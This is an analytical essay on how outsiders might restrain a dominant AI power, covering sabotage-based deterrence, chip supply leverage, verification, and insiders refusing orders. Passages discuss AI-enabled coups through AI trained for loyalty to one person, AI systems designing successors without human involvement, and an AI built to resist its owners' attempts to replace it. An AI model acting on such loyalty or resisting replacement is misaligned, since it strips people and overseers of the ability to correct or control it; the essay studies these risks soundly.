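Outsiders could deprive a dominant AI power of chips or customers and still fail to change what it did. Suppose its leader must choose between keeping unchecked control of the most advanced AI and accepting limits on it, and let p be the leader's own estimate of the chance of keeping control if outsiders object. With the same values as in the earlier example of a ruler choosing between repression and a negotiated exit, outsiders need rewards and punishments worth 20p − 14 in total to change the choice. That is 2 at p = 0.80 and 5.8 at p = 0.99. If the leader sees only a 25% chance that a threatened punishment will happen, the punishment has to be worth 8 in the first case and 23.2 in the second.

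These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on assuming that dominance makes keeping power nearly certain. They also set the value of success at 10, which may be far too low. If unchecked control were worth 100, outsiders would need 74 at p = 0.80 and 94.9 at p = 0.99. The value of control would then be a bigger obstacle than the leader's confidence.

The leader might be less confident if it doubted that it could control its own AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists losing control to the AI as a danger of racing, along with war and being overtaken by a rival. A leader that put the chance of losing control at 20% could not have a p above 0.80. Outsiders with good evidence of this danger might therefore achieve more by sharing that evidence with the leader than by threatening sanctions.

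### Deterrence by sabotage

Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to stop a country from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as capable people, with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a country attacks first only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the attack disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1 and π is 0.5, doubling D from 100 to 200 raises the threshold from 102 to 202. In the AI race, D does not affect the decision, because a country does not make a catastrophe any less likely by waiting.

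In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that if a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

Deterring an AI project works only if rivals can see it, can damage it, and would rather risk war than be dominated. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend all three premises in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that intelligence agencies already have every reason to watch foreign AI projects, and that security at most AI companies is lax. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also think no great power would trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence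 only peacefully.

Critics dispute each premise. In nuclear deterrence, both sides can recognise an attack and usually know who launched it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI progress has no such event. The leader can advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Fear of retaliation may also deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project.

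A rival may also misread what it sees. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because its developers had relied more on better algorithms than on huge data centres. A country that counted only chips and buildings might miss such a breakthrough. It might also wrongly see a large chip purchase meant for ordinary cloud computing as a bid for dominance, and attack for no reason.

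Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested the limit. They do name one activity that would justify sabotage, which is AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about vague limits, but it does less to address the worry about misreading, since a government would have to know what was happening inside a data centre as well as its size.

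The hardest objection is that the threat of sabotage may not give a country a reason to stop its AI programme. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a country loses about as much by stopping as by having its programme sabotaged. If so, it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails. The threat gives it a reason to stop only if continuing would bring some further harm, such as a wider war, or if stopping brings a reward. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the reward might be Chinese restraint, since the United States would have more reason to slow down if China also agreed to hold back its own AI.

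Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would respond with attacks able to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they help readers see which step to dispute.

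### How much delay force could buy

An AI project that survived sabotage could start again. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that attacks on computing power would delay one by roughly one to five years. Attacking data centres alone achieves little because new capacity arrives so quickly. At the recent growth rate, 100 units of computing power become 330 within a year, so a country that lost 90 of the original 100 but kept its supply of new chips would still have 240 at the end of that year.

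Destroying chip factories causes a much longer delay, but only if it happens before the leader has installed the chips it needs. That is also when there is the least evidence that the project is dangerous enough to justify an attack. In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. The government under attack could also take over most of the surviving chips and give them to its leading developer. In the model this nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories, and after a weaker attack the leading developer can end up with more computing power than before.

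The model assumes that the damaged country keeps building at full speed. Investors might refuse to pay for data centres that a foreign power was bombing, though a government that considered them vital could pay instead. The model also leaves out attacks on anything but computing power, so it probably understates what a determined enemy could do.

The first real case came in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. The strikes confirmed that data centres are exposed, but Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) argues that Iran failed in its aim of making people hesitate about the Emirates' AI plans. Iran was also already at war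 with the United States, and it did not hit data centres on American soil. China would take a far greater risk if it attacked there in peacetime.

Some of the critics want to make AI projects harder to sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while dispersing and protecting their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to win the race or restrict it. These measures might well make war less likely, but they would also protect a leading AI power that later refused to accept any limits. Outsiders would therefore give up the threat of sabotage in return for a safer transition.

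Sabotage is a way to prevent dominance. Mazarr and his colleagues noted that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it. Outsiders would therefore have to act before a rival was clearly dominant.

### What might still restrain the leader

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to think that some leverage would last. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney similarly argues that a country can keep its launch systems off any outside network, and that an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave enough to destroy cities.

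A surviving nuclear arsenal would protect its owner from invasion, but it would be much less useful for forcing the dominant AI power to share its technology or accept inspections. A threat to start a nuclear war over access to AI models would be hard to believe, because the country making it would also be destroyed. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on another country's arsenal.

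The leader's advantage could also be smaller than "dominant" suggests. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could steal the files that make up an American model, and so stay close even if its own developers fell behind. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, with large gains in some fields and slow progress in others, such as biology. New weapons would still need to be tested and manufactured. If he is right, the leader would still need things from outsiders for years after pulling ahead.

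Even a leader sure of winning a confrontation might prefer to avoid one. Delaney distinguishes a leader that can defeat any rival from one that can do so while losing almost nothing. The first would still lose trade and divert resources from its own growth, so an offer that let it avoid a confrontation could be attractive. Only the second would leave outsiders with almost nothing to bargain with. Defining a dominant AI power as one that rivals cannot resist partly settles the question in advance, and a real leader might fall well short of that definition.

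### Whether anyone could still refuse an order

In the historical cases, outsiders could warn military officers whose cooperation the ruler needed. Korean commanders advised Chun against martial law, and Matthei refused to sign Pinochet's emergency powers, though there is little evidence that foreign warnings changed their minds.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the state. AI that is better than human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking could do much of this work, and its makers could train it to be loyal to one person. According to the paper, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects would be the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, which could happen even in an established democracy.

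In the earlier example, the officer valued successful repression at 6 and the ruler valued it at 10. At p = 0.99, inducements worth just over 1.84 would make the officer refuse, but changing the ruler's mind would take 5.8. If machines could carry out the order, outsiders would have to persuade the ruler, with inducements about three times as large. A government would also no longer have to worry that its troops were tired or reluctant, as the South Korean police and soldiers were in June 1987.

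This has not happened yet. Armies still consist mostly of people, and AI companies still need researchers and engineers, although Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering. Staff have also been willing to speak up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement on pacing the frontier by 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had made by mid-September in connection with a proposed slowdown. This sequence does not prove that the employees influenced their employers, who also faced outside pressure.

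Some staff went further and left. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and that public attention to the danger surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken" and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

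Neither resignation could block a decision. Pinochet needed the signatures of the other commanders, whom he could not replace that night, but a company can give a departing researcher's work to a colleague or, increasingly, to an AI. Replacing many researchers at once would be harder. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If many followed his advice, the companies might slow down, but they would also lose the people most likely to refuse a dangerous order.

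Outsiders also need insiders for information. The Americans learned of Pinochet's plan because serving officers told them. An engineer who knows a company is breaking a promise could likewise tell a foreign government or a regulator, even if they couldn't stop the work themselves. A project run mainly by AI would have fewer people who could pass on such information.

### Promises made before anyone has won

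The best time to seek limits on a dominant AI power may be before anyone knows who it will be. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever became dominant would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one became dominant, it would no longer have that reason to share.

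Suppose that each country values a share of power at the square root of its size, so each additional bit of power is worth less than the last. If all the power is worth 1, half is worth about 0.71. A country with an even chance of winning everything values that gamble at only 0.50, so it would accept an equal split. Once it thinks its chance of winning is above 71%, it will refuse an equal split and demand a larger share. The leader therefore becomes harder to satisfy as its lead grows, which gives the laggard good reason to bargain early.

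Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it to its promise once it dominated AI, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work on it. The European Community never had this problem with its applicants, because it could keep negotiating until their democracies looked settled and could withhold membership until they joined.

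Inspectors could check whether some kinds of promise were kept. Hendrycks and Khoja mention using chips that report their location and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. These methods suit a limit on the number or use of chips, but would not reveal a better algorithm. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with a similar problem, the dispute in early 1963 over a complete nuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. That summer they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Governments negotiating over AI might also limit only what they could count, such as chips.

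Verification would show that the leader had broken an agreement, but would not make the leader stop. To enforce the agreement, outsiders would need a measure that still worked after the leader had pulled ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues consider joint off-switches, which would let more than one state shut down a project. A leader might accept one while it still feared sabotage, but it could later build a second project without the switch, so inspectors would also have to be able to find secret data centres.

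Delaney considers building the commitment into the AI itself. The United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a model without that rule. The AI would then take the place of the officer who refuses the order. Foreigners would need proof that the training had worked and that no other version existed. Delaney doubts that the United States would be willing to accept such a strict constraint. An AI that resisted its owners' attempts to replace it would also be dangerous if its other goals were wrong.

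### Coalitions of middle powers

Most countries will never be in the race to build advanced AI and can only try to influence those that are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives them a small role. Under this draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from approaching superintelligence, and would be the first members of its executive council. States with "specific leverage over AI development" might join later. The draft keeps the number of parties low so that they can make decisions quickly, but this leaves the two leading powers to decide which other states have enough leverage to join.

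The countries that make chips and chip-making equipment are the obvious candidates to apply pressure. The Netherlands or Taiwan could do serious damage alone, so a coalition would mainly protect its members from retaliation. When the United States pressed the Dutch over sales to China, nobody was ready to help them bear the consequences of refusing. A threat would be more credible if members had a joint fund to compensate for lost sales, or agreed that all of them would stop deliveries if any one was punished.

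Military protection is harder to share. Taiwan relies on American arms, South Korea and Japan host American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. These governments would be pressuring their own protector, and the United States could offer any of them better terms for leaving the coalition. South Korea and Taiwan would find such an offer particularly hard to refuse because both have a hostile neighbour. A coalition facing a dominant China would not have this problem, but it would have less left to withhold because export controls already keep its members' most advanced products from China.

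A nuclear-armed country with no advanced AI of its own might take a more dangerous course. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* suggests that such a country's leader might threaten the American and Chinese AI projects to gain more time to negotiate while the country still had some strength. Hendrycks and Khoja have a similar worry about Russia.

The chip makers could instead ask for commitments in instalments. Schelling's advice to break a large threat into small ones suits their position because chips and machines leave the factory in batches. They could make each delivery depend on that year's inspections, continued access to the best models and a limit on the leader's stockpile. Delaying one shipment would be a believable penalty for a small breach, while a total embargo might not be. The arrangement would last only as long as the leader needed the next delivery, so the coalition would have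 to watch for factories that could replace its members.
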